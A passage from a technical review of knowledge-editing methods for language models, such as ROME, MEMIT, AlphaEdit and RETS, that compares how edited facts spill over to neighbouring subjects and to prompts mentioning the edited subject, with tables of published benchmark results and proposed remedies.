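*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an editing method called RoSE, comes closest to testing similar names directly. It compares raw keys, without whitening, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The keys of different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.04. Changing a statement about a subject into a question or an instruction left the similarity between that subject's keys at 0.88 to 0.92.

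Liu, Si and colleagues infer that the keys of different subjects hardly overlap, and that an editing method can do without C. RoSE replaces C with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. If the keys have equal length, the fraction of an edit that another key receives is then the cosine similarity of the two keys, so an average subject would receive about 4%. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, RoSE scored only 0.4 to 0.5 points below MEMIT-Merge on preserving other answers.

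An average of 0.04 can hide a few pairs with much more overlap, as it did in the data of Hu and colleagues. In an appendix, Liu, Si and colleagues put the similarity of closely related subjects at about 0.5, which would carry half of an edit over to the related subject. They also checked how an edit about the iPhone 16 affected the iPhone 11, and both RoSE and MEMIT-Merge failed. This is a single example, and the two phones share a maker, a product line and most of a name. Their names end in different tokens, so a shared ending can't explain the failure.

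Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of whether an edit changes answers about subjects that share only a final token with the edited one. CounterFact could be used for a partial test, by comparing the neighbours in each record whose names end in the same token as the edited subject's with those whose names don't. All the neighbours share the edited subject's relation and old object, so these could not explain a difference between the two groups. A shared meaning still could, since two subjects whose names end in "University" are both universities.

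Pairs like Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000 would make a cleaner comparison. Both are products with makers, but they have little else in common except how their names end. One could edit a model to answer that Nokia developed Windows 2000, then ask it who makes the Honda S2000 and the Honda S600. If the probability of "Nokia" rose more for the S2000 than for the S600, and this pattern held over many such pairs, the shared ending would be the most likely cause.

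## Prompts that mention the edited subject before asking about another

Editing a fact about the Louvre can change a model's answer about Barack Obama if the prompt mentions the museum first, even though the two have little in common and their names do not look alike. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt named the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call this the problem of "loud facts".

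The neighbour tests described so far can't detect this, because their prompts name only the neighbour. In ordinary use, people often mention several subjects in one text. Someone may ask about the Louvre and then about Obama in the same conversation, and the first question is still in the model's context when it answers the second.

### Putting the edited statement before the question

To measure the problem, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+, a version of CounterFact that places the edited statement before every neighbour prompt. One record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Its neighbours are other French speakers, including the philosopher Montesquieu and the politician Léon Blum. A typical prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

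An unedited model can also fail this test, because the prompt now contains the wrong answer. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that the cause may be recency bias, a tendency to repeat words from the recent text. The table gives neighbourhood scores in per cent. Because an unedited model can fail too, the last two columns show how far each edited model falls below the unedited one.

| Model and method | Plain prompts | With the edited statement | Loss from the edit, plain | Loss from the edit, with the statement |
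|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unedited | 75 | 46 | | |
| FT-L | 52 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| ROME | 72 | 11 | 3 | 35 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 | | |
| FT-L | 71 | 38 | 7 | 14 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 2 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 1 | 20 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 | | |
| FT-L | 79 | 54 | 4 | 9 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 4 | 30 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 1 | 23 |

In GPT-J, the misleading statement alone lowers the score by 20 points. A ROME edit lowers it by another 30, although the same edit lowers the score on plain prompts by only 4.

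Adding the statement also changes which method does the least harm in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, from MEMIT on the plain prompts to FT-L. Some of FT-L's advantage probably comes from making weaker edits. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports that in GPT-J, FT-L made the new answer more probable than the old one on only 45% of rephrased questions about the edited fact, compared with 99% for ROME.

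The KL divergence supports the same conclusion. Adding the statement made the divergence about 5 times larger for ROME on GPT-J and 11 times larger for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times larger for FT-L.

The neighbourhood magnitude is harder to interpret. In the unedited GPT-J, it rose from about 7 to 11 percentage points when the statement was added, even though the score fell. This is probably because the statement indicates what kind of answer is expected, such as the name of a language, which makes the right answer more probable for facts the model already predicts reliably. After a ROME edit, the magnitude with the statement was −12 points, so the new object was on average much more probable than the true one.

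Subtracting the unedited model's score doesn't fully separate the effect of the edit from that of the misleading prompt. Editing might make the model more likely to copy "English" from the statement, so their combined effect would be larger than the sum of their separate effects. A better control would name Darrieux without giving her language, such as "Danielle Darrieux was an actress." The Louvre example suggests that naming the subject can be enough, but CounterFact+ always includes the new object.

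### Why a dissimilar key is no protection

On a plain prompt, the edit hardly changes the edited layer's output for Obama if his key is nothing like the Louvre's.

When the prompt mentions the Louvre first, the same layer also processes the Louvre's last token. The key there is close to the edited key, so the layer adds nearly the whole edit at that position, as intended. Attention in later layers can then carry the altered value to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer about Obama. Separating Obama's key more cleanly from the Louvre's would not prevent this, because the altered value enters the context at the Louvre's token.

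Even in an unedited model, the vector for the Louvre contains information about Paris, which the later layers have to leave out of an answer about Obama. They do this less well after an edit, so the new value must differ from an ordinary one in some way that affects the attention layers.

If this account is right, an edit could affect questions of any kind. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, tested this by placing the edited statement before multiple-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. GPT-J's accuracy was 74.1% before editing and 74.4% after ROME edits. Llama 3 8B's went from 79.4% to 79.1%. Only GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, did clearly worse, falling from 76.5% to 72.8% with ROME and to 64.7% with PMET. However, the new object is seldom one of the answer options, so the test would miss many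 cases in which the model had become more likely to output "Rome".

### Tracing the wrong answer to attention

Wang and colleagues propose that the later attention layers give too much weight to the edited subject. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, and copies information from them in proportion to their weights. Wang and colleagues call the change in these weights after an edit "attention drift".

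The study mainly used GPT-J, with ROME edits to layer 5. The 1,683 facts came from CounterFact and a similar set of altered Wikidata facts, and GPT-4 helped to remove neighbours related to the edited subject. When the prompt included the edited statement, the edited model gave the new object an average probability of 24.9% and the right answer 10.5%.

To find where the error enters, they ran the edited model on these prompts and recorded the output of every component. They then ran the unedited model on the same prompts, but replaced some of its components' outputs with the recorded ones, six layers at a time. If the probability of the right answer fell sharply, that would mean the recorded outputs from those layers carried the error.

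The whole edit lowered that probability by 5.26 percentage points. Replacing MLP outputs lowered it by up to 4.59 points, with a strong effect around the edited layer. Replacing attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74 points, most strongly in the middle and upper layers at the prompt's last token. The two figures add up to more than the total because they measure the same error at different stages. The edited MLP creates the altered value, and attention later carries it to the last token.

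This experiment can't show whether the heads assign their weights differently or only read a different value with the same weights, so Wang and colleagues compared the weights before and after each edit. They measured the change in weights at the last token as a KL divergence, summed over the heads of the layers that mattered most. This sum correlated with the new object's probability at 0.49. When they used only the change in weight on the edited subject's last token, and only the most affected head in each layer, the correlation was 0.55. Summing that change over all heads gave 0.43.

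Wang and colleagues conclude that the main trigger is a few heads with excessive attention to the subject. The correlations alone support this only weakly, since even 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation. In a second test, which asked about unrelated attributes of the edited subject itself, the correlation was higher for the overall drift (0.62) than for the most affected heads (0.53). On the neighbour prompts, though, the drift was a far better predictor than the size or direction of the edit's change to the hidden state (the vector passed between layers), whose correlations were all between 0.01 and 0.02.

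The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues ran the edited model with the attention weights that the unedited model had used on the same prompt. Doing this in ten consecutive layers raised the right answer's probability by 28.6% and cut the new object's by 54.0%, both in relative terms. Restoring only the attention weight on the edited subject's last token had nearly the same effect, which supports the claim about that token more directly than the correlations do.

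Applying these changes to the averages above would bring the right answer to about 13.4%, close to the unedited model's 13.8%, but leave the new object at about 11.5%. Zhang and colleagues measured only 4.6% for the new object in the unedited GPT-J on a similar test, so excessive attention probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The rest may arise because the heads still read the altered value, even with their original weights.

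### Why an edit attracts attention

The value that ROME writes can make the new object more probable by containing the right information for later heads to copy, or by making those heads attend more strongly to the subject. Nothing in the search for this value discourages the second option, because the question in the edit's own prompt is about that subject. But when a prompt mentions Darrieux and then asks about Montesquieu, the extra attention to Darrieux interferes with the answer about Montesquieu.

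Wang and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. They blocked the search from using the attention weights, so it could improve only the information the heads copied. For about half the facts, the new object still reached a probability above 95%. For the rest, it often stayed very low. The table compares the two groups, with all figures in per cent.

| Facts and method | Edit succeeds | Works on paraphrases | Neighbour score with the edited statement |
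|---|---|---|---|
| Easy facts, unedited | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| Easy facts, ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| Easy facts, attention blocked | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard facts, unedited | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| Hard facts, ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| Hard facts, attention blocked | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

For the easy facts, ordinary ROME attracts attention that the edit doesn't need. Blocking this shortcut recovers more than half of the lost neighbour score and leaves the success rate at 100%. The hard facts seem to depend on the shortcut. Ordinary ROME also tends to cause more attention drift on facts that are harder to edit without the shortcut, with a correlation of 0.75 between difficulty and drift. But even with the shortcut blocked, the neighbour score for the easy facts remained about 16 points below the unedited model's, another sign that attention is only part of the cause.

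### Penalising the drift during the edit

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), which adds a penalty to the search for the new value. They set a limit for each layer, equal to the largest attention weight that any of its heads in the unedited model gives from the last token of the edit's prompt to the subject's last token. During the search, any head that exceeds its layer's limit adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence between its original and current attention weights.

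Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has three heads that give the subject weights of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. The limit is 0.40. The penalty applies if a new value raises the second head's weight to 0.60, but not if it raises it to 0.35, so the edit can still redirect some attention. In tests with ROME on GPT-J, penalising every head, even those within the limit, gave worse results for both edit success and the preservation of other answers.

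The penalty uses only prompts about the edited subject, so it can help neighbours only if its effect carries over to prompts the search never used. The table gives the neighbourhood score when the edited statement comes before the question, and the share of paraphrased questions about the edited fact on which the new answer scored higher than the old one. All figures are percentages for single edits.

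| Model and method | Neighbour score, unedited | After the edit | With SADR | Paraphrases, ordinary edit | Paraphrases, with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 62.0 | 38.0 | 47.4 | 95.5 | 93.2 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 62.0 | 39.8 | 47.5 | 92.7 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 64.3 | 52.2 | 58.5 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 64.3 | 30.6 | 45.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
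| Llama 3 8B, PMET | 64.3 | 32.1 | 51.2 | 99.4 | 97.0 |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 58.3 | 8.8 | 35.0 | 98.8 | 96.1 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 58.3 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 90.5 | 89.2 |
| GPT-NeoX, PMET | 58.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 95.2 | 93.1 |

On GPT-J and Llama 3, SADR recovers between 35% and 60% of the score lost to the edit. It also raises the score after MEMIT from 35.8% to 55.4% on Llama 2 13B, and from 32.6% to 41.6% on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. On GPT-NeoX, it recovers about half of the loss from ROME but less than a tenth of the losses from MEMIT and PMET.

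SADR barely changes the scores on plain neighbour prompts. For ROME on GPT-J, it raises the plain score by 0.6 points and the score on prompts that include the edited statement by 19. This is consistent with the two tests measuring different routes for bleed, because a penalty on attention to the edited subject can do little when the prompt doesn't mention that subject.

Success on the edit's own prompt falls only slightly, by at most 0.5 points in eight of the nine combinations in the table and by 2.5 points for MEMIT on GPT-NeoX. Wang and colleagues say that success on the edit prompt and its paraphrases falls by less than 3%, but the paraphrase score for PMET on GPT-J falls by 3.6 points.

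On paraphrased questions, the average probability of the new answer falls from about 77% to 54% for ROME on GPT-J and from 64% to 47% on Llama 3. The score hardly changes because the new answer usually remains more probable than the old one, but a user who samples the model's answers would see the new fact less often. Wang and colleagues also varied the learning rate, the number of search steps and the existing penalty in ordinary ROME. For the same loss of edit strength, SADR preserved more of the other answers than any of these adjustments did.

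They found that MEND also fails on GPT-J, as does WISE, which keeps edits in a side memory. With the edited statement in the prompt, the neighbourhood scores were 5.4% for MEND and 5.9% for WISE. Penalising attention drift raised them only to 7.4% and 12.7%. MEND passed just 11.8% of the plain prompts in this test, so attention to the edited subject can't be its main problem.

### Differences between model families

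Zhang and colleagues repeated the CounterFact+ test, which they call Prefix Distraction, on 10,310 neighbour prompts and added Llama-2-7B. In their test, GPT-J scored 64.8% before editing, 32.6% after ROME and 39.3% after MEMIT, close to the original results.

On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT did more harm than ROME, the reverse of the order on the GPT models. The unedited score of 58.4% fell to 46.7% after ROME but to 25.4% after MEMIT. Wang and colleagues also found that MEMIT did more harm on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues suggest, from experiments with MEMIT, that spreading an edit over several layers generally reduces the problem. This fits the GPT results, but it can't be the deciding factor on Llama, where ROME does less harm even though it edits a single layer. Settings such as the choice of layers may matter more.

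Larger models are not reliably safer either. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues saw preliminary signs of improvement with size, up to GPT-J, but noted that the unedited models improved too. In the later tests, GPT-NeoX, the largest model, had the largest losses. Some of its failures may reflect general damage from the edits. Its score on Wang and colleagues' fluency measure, which falls when text becomes repetitive, dropped from 619 to 580 after ROME and to 510 after PMET.

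The size of the problem also depends on which facts are used. When Wang and colleagues replaced CounterFact with a mixture of zsRE questions and recent facts from Wikipedia, ROME lowered GPT-J's score only from 35.4% to 31.8%, and SADR raised it to 36.8%. But the unedited model already failed most of these prompts, so there were fewer correct answers for the edit to damage.

### Matching the effect of a statement in the prompt

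Zhang and colleagues instead argue that the failures come from overfitting, because the search optimizes only the link between one prompt and one answer. As a result, the edited model tends to give the new object whenever the prompt contains the edited subject or relation. For ROME and MEMIT, the subject seems to matter much more than the relation. After ROME edits, GPT-J's score fell from 80.4% to 6.8% on questions about other attributes of the edited subject, but only from 84.3% to 79.6% on plain questions about other subjects with the same relation. The Louvre example also fits, since being located somewhere and being born there are different relations.

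The overfitting explanation is compatible with attention drift. Overfitting describes what goes wrong in the search for a value, and attention drift may be one way the resulting value leads the model to output the new object.

Their remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), uses the unedited model as a guide. They put the new fact into its prompt, such as "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", and ask the question whose answer the edit is meant to change. They record the subject's vector at a later layer and the probabilities of the next token. They then search for a new value that makes the edited model match both and also makes the new object probable. The edited model should therefore treat the new fact much as an unedited model treats a fact in its prompt.

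With ROME on GPT-J, LTI raised the neighbourhood score with the edited statement in the prompt from 32.6% to 49.7%, and lowered success on paraphrases from 99.3% to 96.3%. SADR's figures for the same model and method are almost identical, although the test sets differ. With MEMIT on Llama-2-7B, LTI raised the neighbourhood score from 25.4% to 36.8% and lowered success on paraphrases from 96.8% to 91.7%.

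Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of LTI that each lacked one part. Results were similar to ordinary ROME's without the target for the next-token probabilities, but some of the benefit remained without the target for the subject's vector. This suggests that ordinary edits do harm partly because they push the new object's probability higher than a plain statement of the fact would.

### Whether edits need the extra attention

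*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) measured what each layer contributed to the new answer in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. After fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT, attention in the middle and late layers supplied most of the shift towards the new object. The pattern was similar for in-context editing, which changes no weights, so reliance on attention is not necessarily a sign of a bad edit. Evidence for attention drift has to come from comparisons like those of Wang and colleagues, which show that attention goes to the wrong subject.

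Holmov and colleagues go further and claim that excessive attention is how ROME and MEMIT edits succeed, not merely a side effect. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 4.55 to the object's logit after a ROME edit, compared with 0.13 for the original fact in the unedited model, and attention contributions rose sharply in the following layers. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, the rise came later, in layers 19 to 21. The later MLP layers behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask that reversed most edits also removed most of the extra attention contribution, and keeping it in place during ROME editing lowered the success rate from 98% to 38%.

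SADR restrains excessive attention without making many edits fail, which suggests that much of the extra attention is unnecessary. This may not conflict with the result from Holmov and colleagues, because they measured a different quantity, how much the attention layers add to the object's logit. That amount can grow even when the attention weights stay the same, if heads copy a stronger value. SADR restrains only the weights, and only above a limit. The mask also sets part of the edited matrix to zero, so it weakens the new value itself as well as the attention the value receives.

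When Wang and colleagues blocked the search from using attention weights as a shortcut, about half of the edits worked well, but many of the others did not, which suggests a middle position. Holmov and colleagues did not test neighbours, so it is unknown whether the edits that still worked under their mask would also change a later answer about someone else.

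## How the bleed differs between methods that rewrite the weights

Most of the evidence so far comes from ROME, but edits made with other methods that rewrite weights can bleed into different subjects. In ROME's formula, the fraction of an edit that reaches another subject depends on the two subjects' keys and on C, the matrix that summarises the keys of ordinary text. A method that reads the key at a different token or replaces C should therefore change which subjects an edit affects.

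| Method | Where it reads the key | Layers it changes in GPT-2 XL | What protects other keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Subject's last token | One middle layer | A penalty on changes to ordinary text, through C |
| MEMIT | Subject's last token | 13 to 17 | The same penalty, with an adjustable weight |
| PMET | Subject's last token | Several | The same penalty as in MEMIT |
| AlphaEdit | Subject's last token | 13 to 17 | A ban on changes along directions that ordinary keys use |
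| RETS | Prompt's last token | 36 | C, plus the keys of other subjects at the same position |

PMET differs from MEMIT mainly in how it searches for the new value. During the search it adjusts the outputs of both attention and the MLP, but it writes only the MLP's part into the weights, to keep the MLP from storing information that attention would normally supply.

Constrained fine-tuning (FT-L) and MEND both start from the gradient, which shows how each weight would have to change to make the new answer more probable after the edit's prompt. Neither method selects a key, so they are useful comparisons with methods that do.

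### The fraction that reaches another key

*AlphaEdit* gives the update formulas of MEMIT and AlphaEdit for a whole batch of edits. For a single edit in a single layer, they simplify to something close to ROME's. If the edited subject has key k* and another subject has key k, the other subject receives this fraction of the intended change:

| Method | Fraction received by k |
|---|---|
| ROME | (k · C⁻¹k*) / (k* · C⁻¹k*) |
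| MEMIT | (k · C⁻¹k*) / (w + k* · C⁻¹k*) |
| AlphaEdit | (k · Pk*) / (1 + k* · Pk*) |

Here C is an average over ordinary tokens, w is the weight MEMIT gives to protecting them, and P is AlphaEdit's projection, described below.

ROME and MEMIT have the same numerator. A larger w shrinks the effect on every key, including the edited one, so within a layer the ratio of the other subject's change to the edited subject's change stays the same. MEMIT's penalty therefore reduces bleed from a single edit only by weakening the edit, and it can weaken it a lot. The configuration for GPT-2 XL sets w to 20,000, and an ordinary token's key has a whitened similarity to itself of 6,400 on average. A subject with that value would get 6,400 / 26,400, or about 24%, of the target change in a layer. This figure is rough because names probably have higher values and MEMIT makes up some of the shortfall in the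 next layer.

Spreading the change over several layers could still reduce the bleed to a neighbouring subject, because its key may be close to the edited subject's in one layer but not in another. The formula for a single layer can't show how large this effect is.

### Neighbour scores after a single edit

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on CounterFact, using 10,000 records for GPT-2 XL, 2,000 for GPT-J and 1,000 for Llama-2-7B. They also added questions on other facts about the edited subject. A model passes one of these questions if the answer it gave before the edit is still more probable than the edit's new object, so an unedited model always scores 100%. All figures in the table are percentages.

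| Method | Neighbours, GPT-2 XL | Neighbours, GPT-J | Neighbours, Llama-2 | Subject's other facts, GPT-2 XL | Subject's other facts, GPT-J | Subject's other facts, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.6 | 83.7 | 81.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 76.0 | 79.4 | 77.4 | 41.1 | 48.5 | 53.6 |
| PMET | 76.0 | 79.6 | | 47.6 | 55.6 | |
| FT-L | 70.6 | 80.1 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 89.1 | 99.7 |
| MEND | 51.7 | 53.8 | | 85.6 | 99.2 | |

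ROME's neighbour scores are within about half a point of those Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for the two GPT models. PMET's are almost identical to ROME's. PMET searches for the value differently, and because Liu, Liu and colleagues restricted it to one layer, the comparison mostly isolates that difference. The change in search hardly affected the neighbours, as expected if the overlap between keys determines how much of an edit each neighbour receives.

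FT-L's good scores on the newer models include a misleading one for Llama-2, where most of the edits failed. The new answer beat the old one on only 24.2% of the edit prompts, compared with 13.8% before any editing. On GPT-J, FT-L edits succeeded on 99.6% of the edit prompts but only 47.4% of paraphrases, while ROME succeeded on 99.0% of paraphrases. An edit that works for only one wording is less likely to change answers about other subjects.

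MEND shows nearly the opposite pattern to ROME. In GPT-J it left 99.2% of the edited subject's other facts intact, but the neighbour score fell by 30 points. General damage to the model probably isn't the cause, because that would have affected the subject's other facts too. The edits seem to be tied to the wording of the question instead of the subject. They succeeded on 96.8% of the edit prompts but 51.2% of paraphrases, and they often changed the answer when the same question named someone else. This fits the earlier example, in which a MEND edit about Pierre Curie changed the model's answer about Robert Millikan's field.

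Liu, Liu and colleagues tested MEMIT separately, on 1,000 records for GPT-2 XL. A single edit lowered the neighbour score from 78.7% to 77.4%, about half of ROME's loss. MEMIT's edits also succeeded less often, on 94.9% of edit prompts and 79.5% of paraphrases, compared with 100% and 96.4% for ROME. More of the subject's other facts survived, 61.3% with MEMIT and 41.1% with ROME. Weaker edits would produce all of these differences, so the results don't show that MEMIT separates subjects better than ROME.

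### Why ROME disturbs the subject's other facts

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, ROME changes few answers about neighbours but more than half of the tested answers on other facts about the edited subject. The location of the key explains both results. Every question that opens with the subject's name produces the same key and so receives the whole edit. In an example from Liu, Liu and colleagues, ROME edited GPT-2 XL to give Lionel Messi's native language as Chinese, and the model's answer about his club also changed from Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua.

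The two kinds of score are not directly comparable because the tests start from different baselines. In the test of the subject's other facts, the right answer is the unedited model's first choice, often by a wide margin. The neighbour prompts include many that the unedited model already got wrong or only just got right. ROME's result on the other facts is therefore worse than the raw scores suggest.

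### Moving the key to the end of the prompt

If the bleed depends on the key, taking the key from a different token should change which answers the edit damages. The key at the last token of "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" reflects both the subject and the relation. A question about the Louvre's city may produce a similar key, while a question about the tower's height may not. An edit to that key should therefore preserve the answer about the tower's height but could change the answer about the Louvre's city.

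Liu, Liu and colleagues make this change in their method, RETS. They chose the position using a variant of causal tracing that adds noise to the words for the relation instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an MLP or attention output at the prompt's last token recovered an average of 2.23 percentage points of the right answer's probability across layers, while restoring one at any other position recovered no more than 0.06. The effect was much weaker in Llama-2, at 0.06 points for the last token and at most 0.02 elsewhere.

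They then looked at which words the vector at that token pointed to. Words that could complete the relation, such as language names after "is a native speaker of", became more common up to about layer 36 of GPT-2 XL and then levelled off. RETS therefore edits layer 36 in that model, layer 18 in GPT-J and layer 23 in Llama-2. The first version of RETS in the table below uses only ROME's protection for ordinary text, and the full version also protects other subjects.

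| Model and method | Neighbours (%) | Subject's other facts (%) | Paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76.0 | 41.1 | 96.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without the subject constraint | 35.1 | 86.9 | 67.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, full RETS | 68.6 | 78.5 | 71.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79.4 | 48.5 | 99.0 |
| GPT-J, RETS without the subject constraint | 23.7 | 90.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-J, full RETS | 65.5 | 83.3 | 74.2 |

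As predicted, removing the extra constraint roughly doubles the share of the subject's other facts that survive, but the new object becomes more probable than the correct one on about two-thirds of neighbour prompts in GPT-2 XL and three-quarters in GPT-J. This is among the best evidence that overlapping keys cause bleed, because it comes from changing where the method reads the key rather than from a correlation.

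RETS also edits a later layer than ROME, which could have contributed. Liu, Liu and colleagues checked this by making the edit at different layers. The neighbour score varied but was even worse in some earlier layers, so they conclude that the choice of token matters more. The check used only 50 prompts, so although it is evidence against a simple effect of depth, it could have missed a small one.

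They also found that the keys at the prompt's last token had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 among neighbour prompts. In the 2026 tests of RoSE on Qwen2.5-7B, the keys of different subjects averaged only 0.04, although those subjects were not specifically neighbours. Paraphrases of the edit were less similar at the last token than neighbour prompts, averaging 0.39. These averages suggest that the wording often affects the key more than the subject does. This is a serious problem for editing at that token, because an edit should reach a reworded question about the tower and miss the same question about the Louvre.

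### Adding other subjects to the penalty

The full version of RETS tries to separate the subjects by adding a second term to ROME's objective. ROME's term sums the squared changes over ordinary keys, and the new term does the same for the keys of many factual prompts about different subjects, read at each prompt's last token. In the formula, C becomes C + N, where N is built from the new keys as C is from the ordinary ones, and u becomes (C + N)⁻¹k*. Liu, Liu and colleagues took the new keys from 20,000 CounterFact prompts.

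The constraint recovers 77% of the lost neighbour score in GPT-2 XL and 70% in GPT-J, but the scores remain well below ROME's. These figures may be too high, because the test prompts also come from CounterFact and may share wording or subjects with the prompts used for the constraint. On Llama-2, full RETS scored 72.3% on neighbours, compared with 77.4% for ROME, and kept 83.1% of the subject's other facts.

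The protection has a drawback, which the earlier toy case can illustrate. In that case, C had the diagonal entries 4 and 1, the edited key was (1,1), and the edit had to add 10 to the new object's lead. If N comes from 15 prompts about other subjects, all with the key (0,1), the diagonal entries become 4 and 16.

| Key | Added to the new object's lead by ROME | Added with the extra constraint |
|---|---|---|
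| (1,1), edited | 10 | 10 |
| (1,0), common in ordinary text | 2 | 8 |
| (0,1), other subjects | 8 | 2 |

The constraint now protects the other subjects better, but it moves the edit to the direction that ordinary text uses most. Something similar seems to happen in the real models. On a fluency measure that falls when generated text becomes repetitive, GPT-2 XL scored 626 after RETS without the constraint and 577 with it. GPT-J's score fell from 618 to 542. Liu, Liu and colleagues also attribute this to the constraint interfering with the protection of ordinary keys.

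C may matter less for neighbours than its place in the formula suggests. To save computation on Llama-2, they left C out of both ROME and RETS and report that this made little or no difference. ROME's loss on that model was 3.8 points, between its losses on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. RoSE also omits C and had similarly little trouble with neighbours.

### What AlphaEdit's projection protects

AlphaEdit keeps the key at the subject's last token but replaces the penalty on ordinary keys with a hard constraint. It computes a matrix like C from a sample of 100,000 keys that represent the knowledge to preserve. It then splits the space of keys into directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how large the sampled keys' components are along it. The projection P removes every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01, so AlphaEdit changes the weights only along the remaining directions.

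If a sampled key has no component along those directions, its output can't change, however large the edit is. The directions along which a set of keys has no component make up their null space, and the guarantee in *AlphaEdit* depends on it. In practice the guarantee is approximate. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so a sample of 100,000 will normally have at least a small component along every direction, and its exact null space would probably be empty. The cut-off ignores the sample's components along the directions where they are smallest.

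The projection protects the Louvre even if it isn't in the sample, provided its key is a combination of well-used directions. But AlphaEdit puts the whole edit in the remaining directions, so the edit can affect the Louvre through any part of its key that lies along them. The fraction (k · Pk*) / (1 + k* · Pk*) depends only on how much the two keys overlap in those remaining directions.

Suppose the toy keys have a third entry that is zero in all the sampled text, and that the edited key is (1,1,1). Ignoring the 1 in the denominator, which slightly weakens the edit, AlphaEdit adds 10 to the third weight and nothing to the others. The outputs for the keys (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) don't change. But a similar landmark with the key (0,1,1) receives the entire edit, because it shares the edited key's third entry, which was always zero in the sample.

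ROME would do almost the same as AlphaEdit here. If C's third diagonal entry were 0.01, say, ROME would pass 0.2% of the edit to (1,0,0), 1% to (0,1,0) and 99.8% to (0,1,1). Dividing by C already pushes an edit towards rare directions, and AlphaEdit's projection goes further by setting the small remainders to zero. One edit may bleed into a close neighbour about as much with either method. The difference should grow over thousands of edits, because ROME's small changes to ordinary text add up.

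### AlphaEdit and ROME on UniEdit

Chen and colleagues also tested single AlphaEdit edits on UniEdit, and the table compares them with ROME's edits. Locality is again the percentage of answers across all question types that stayed the same after the edit.

| Model | Locality, ROME | Locality, AlphaEdit | Edit success, ROME | Edit success, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.76 | 95.90 | 92.02 | 92.26 |
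| GPT-J | 96.41 | 97.60 | 98.98 | 99.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.12 | 98.72 | 75.81 | 84.09 |

On Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit lost 1.3% of the answers, about a quarter of ROME's 4.9%. AlphaEdit's edits also succeeded more often, so weaker edits can't explain the difference. On GPT-2 XL, however, AlphaEdit lost slightly more answers than ROME. We also can't tell from the Llama result how much the projection contributes, because AlphaEdit changed five layers and ROME changed only one. A comparison with single MEMIT edits would have been more useful, because MEMIT changes the same layers as AlphaEdit.

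Both methods did better than plain fine-tuning, which lost 6.5% to 10.3% of the answers. But some of the questions are about the edited subject, so AlphaEdit's advantage on Llama could come partly from those questions.

### How the damage grows with more edits

Editing in sequence is a harder test. In *AlphaEdit*'s main experiment, each model received 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 batches of 100, and each batch started from the weights left by the previous one. The first percentage in the table is the neighbour score after all 2,000 edits, and the one in brackets is the share of edits for which the new object was more probable than the old one.

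| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.5 (22.2) | 83.1 (16.2) | 89.5 (7.9) |
| Fine-tuning | 57.1 (63.6) | 43.4 (92.2) | 46.6 (83.3) |
| MEND | 49.2 (50.8) | 53.9 (46.2) | 45.4 (63.2) |
| ROME | 52.7 (54.6) | 52.1 (57.5) | 49.4 (64.4) |
| MEMIT | 60.5 (94.7) | 63.6 (98.6) | 51.6 (65.7) |
| AlphaEdit | 66.4 (99.5) | 75.5 (99.8) | 67.9 (98.9) |

Several of these figures measure collapse more than bleed. Each test compares two answers, so a model that had lost all useful knowledge would pass about half the time on both measures. ROME on GPT-2 XL and MEND on the two GPT models score close to that. With fine-tuning on GPT-J, by contrast, 92% of the edits worked while the neighbour score fell below 50%, so the new objects do seem to have spread to the neighbours.

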